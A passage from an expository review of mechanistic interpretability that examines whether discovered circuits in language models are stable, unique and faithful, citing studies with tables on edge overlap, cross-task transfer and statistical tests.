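Other circuits may also work even when every random start produces the same one, because an optimiser can consistently reach one of several good solutions. Finding the others requires a deliberate search, such as Chen and colleagues' method of penalising overlap between circuits. Node masks also have fewer ways to differ than edge masks, because they don't specify which connections between nodes are included.

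The objective matters as well. Chen and colleagues repeated Edge Pruning on the indirect-object task from several random starts, once with its usual KL divergence and once with a loss that rewards only the right answer:

| Objective | Average size | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 499 edges | 34% | 226 |
| Right answer only | 320 edges | 6% | 35 |

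With KL divergence, nearly half of an average circuit appears in every run. Chen and colleagues regard this stability as a side effect of having to match probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A more demanding test would also produce this stability if fewer circuits could pass it, which is a reason to use such a test.

Changing the data is another way to check stability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the same prompts 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each sample. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits shared an average of 56% of their combined edges. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

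They separate two problems that both lead to varying circuits. Instability means that the data or the method is too noisy to identify a circuit reliably, and more prompts or better estimates could reduce it. Non-identifiability means that several circuits would pass the test even with unlimited data. Their experiments measure instability, and they found that the effects of individual edges were already noisy. The true effect of patching a single edge in GPT-2 Small typically varied between prompts by about half its average, and EAP's estimates varied by more than their average.

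However, many of the circuits in this study were not faithful. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the indirect-object circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, whatever the settings. Disagreement among unfaithful circuits is weak evidence about whether faithful circuits are unique.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

A single circuit can also combine mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other, entity binding, asks which object is in a given box after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C." They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is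 no better than ablating everything:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits found separately for addition and entity binding fail on each other's prompts, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks does well on both. It shows no sign of a new, shared mechanism. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who did not know the tasks were mixed might describe this faithful circuit as one algorithm. The size limit of 5% of the model's edges, or about 80,000, leaves room for more than one mechanism.

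Rai and colleagues then asked whether the same thing happens within a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the kind of words but keeping the rule that determines the answer. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by a margin larger than the choice of test prompts would be expected to produce.

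| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms within one task. The 86 that fail in only one direction are ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. Some failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

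The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. The failure threshold also accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the search. Since repeated searches on similar data can give quite different circuits, some failures may come from the search. In sequence completion, every pair transferred in both directions, so a change of wording does not always produce a different circuit.

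Coarse nodes can make a model's computation on a task look more uniform across examples than it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits of whole components recur across the examples of a task but also overlap heavily between tasks, because they contain largely the same MLP layers. Circuits of neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next.

Rai and colleagues propose computing attribution scores for each prompt, clustering prompts with similar scores, and then searching for one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, because similar scores do not guarantee the same mechanism.

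### Checking against known mechanisms

One reply to these doubts is to test the methods on models whose circuits are known, such as those in InterpBench. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, these known circuits agreed with the full models on 97–100% of held-out answers, as expected. Misranking among discovered circuits was also less common in these models than in ordinary language models (8.7% against 18.0% under interchange ablation).

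The same experiments show why agreement with the model cannot identify a mechanism. On one InterpBench task, the known circuit agreed with the full model on 97.8% of answers. Circuits of the same size from all four search methods agreed more often on average, and those from EAP-IG agreed on 100%. Some of these circuits may overlap heavily with the known one, but a researcher who did not know the mechanism and chose the circuit with the highest agreement would have rejected the known circuit.

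Success on InterpBench is also limited evidence about ordinary models. Its models are partly synthetic, and Geng and colleagues doubt that their mechanisms are as complex as those that arise in normal training. Chen and colleagues object more generally that a benchmark with one correct circuit assumes that only one exists, which is the point in dispute. A model built to use one mechanism may still contain other subgraphs that produce the same answers.

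### Statistical tests

Another reply is to replace informal judgements about circuits with hypothesis tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) proposes tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Makou and colleagues cite this work to support their remark that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

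A simple test of this kind compares a circuit with random ones. Makou and colleagues drew 100 random circuits of the same size for each of their 75 circuits, and the discovered circuit always performed best. A circuit no better than a random one would have a 1 in 101 chance of outperforming all 100. The test is easy to pass, though, because a random set of edges often contains few complete paths from the input to the output. A comparison with another optimised circuit would be harder and more relevant.

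Tests on a finished circuit also don't measure the uncertainty in finding it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that Shi and colleagues' tests take the circuit as fixed, so they cannot show whether another sample of prompts would have produced a different one. A circuit could pass every test even if many other circuits would pass too.

### Circuits as useful localisation

The most modest reply is that a circuit locates parts of the model that matter, even if it is not the mechanism. Chen and colleagues think that discovered circuits are meaningful and affect the model's behaviour, but that each is one of many that could support the task. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic view, on which an explanation needs to be unique only if the goal is to understand the model. If the goal is to predict or control its behaviour, several explanations can be equally good.

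Anthropic's interpretability team now also puts more weight on use. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved from trying to understand models fully towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months.

Localisation is a weaker claim than mechanism, but removing a behaviour still requires a circuit that is necessary to it. Ablating a circuit that is only sufficient may leave a backup or another route intact. When Makou and colleagues ablated their 75 copying circuits, accuracy fell to zero for 69 and to less than half a percent for the other six, which is strong evidence of necessity on that task. A person choosing what to edit would also need to know what else the same components do.

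Predictions about the intact model can provide evidence for the stronger claim. Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating Mary's name would cause errors in GPT-2 Small, and Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would make their model leave out a closing bracket. Both predictions came true in models with nothing ablated, so context distortion cannot explain the results. A rival account might lead to the same prediction, so prompts are most informative when the two accounts imply different results.
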